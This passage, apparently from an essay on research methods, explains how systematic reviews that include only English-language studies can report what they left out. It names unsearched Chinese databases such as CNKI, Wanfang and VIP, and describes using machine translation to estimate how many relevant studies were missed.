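With little extra work, a team that includes only English-language studies can still say at which stage it excluded other languages and name the databases it did not search. *Ginsenoside Profiles of Wild-Simulated and Forest-Grown Panax ginseng* does this in one sentence of its limitations section, naming CNKI, Wanfang and VIP and noting that some Chinese-language studies are therefore missing. The team can also write that it found no English-language study of a subject, instead of claiming that none exists.

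With a little more work, a review team can search without the language filter, run one query in a Chinese database, and report how many records it left out. It can screen a sample of their titles with a free translation tool to estimate how many are relevant. Readers could then use the calculation described earlier to work out how much the missing papers might change the result. Among the 2,271 reviews, only about three combined an English-only rule with machine translation to estimate what they had missed.
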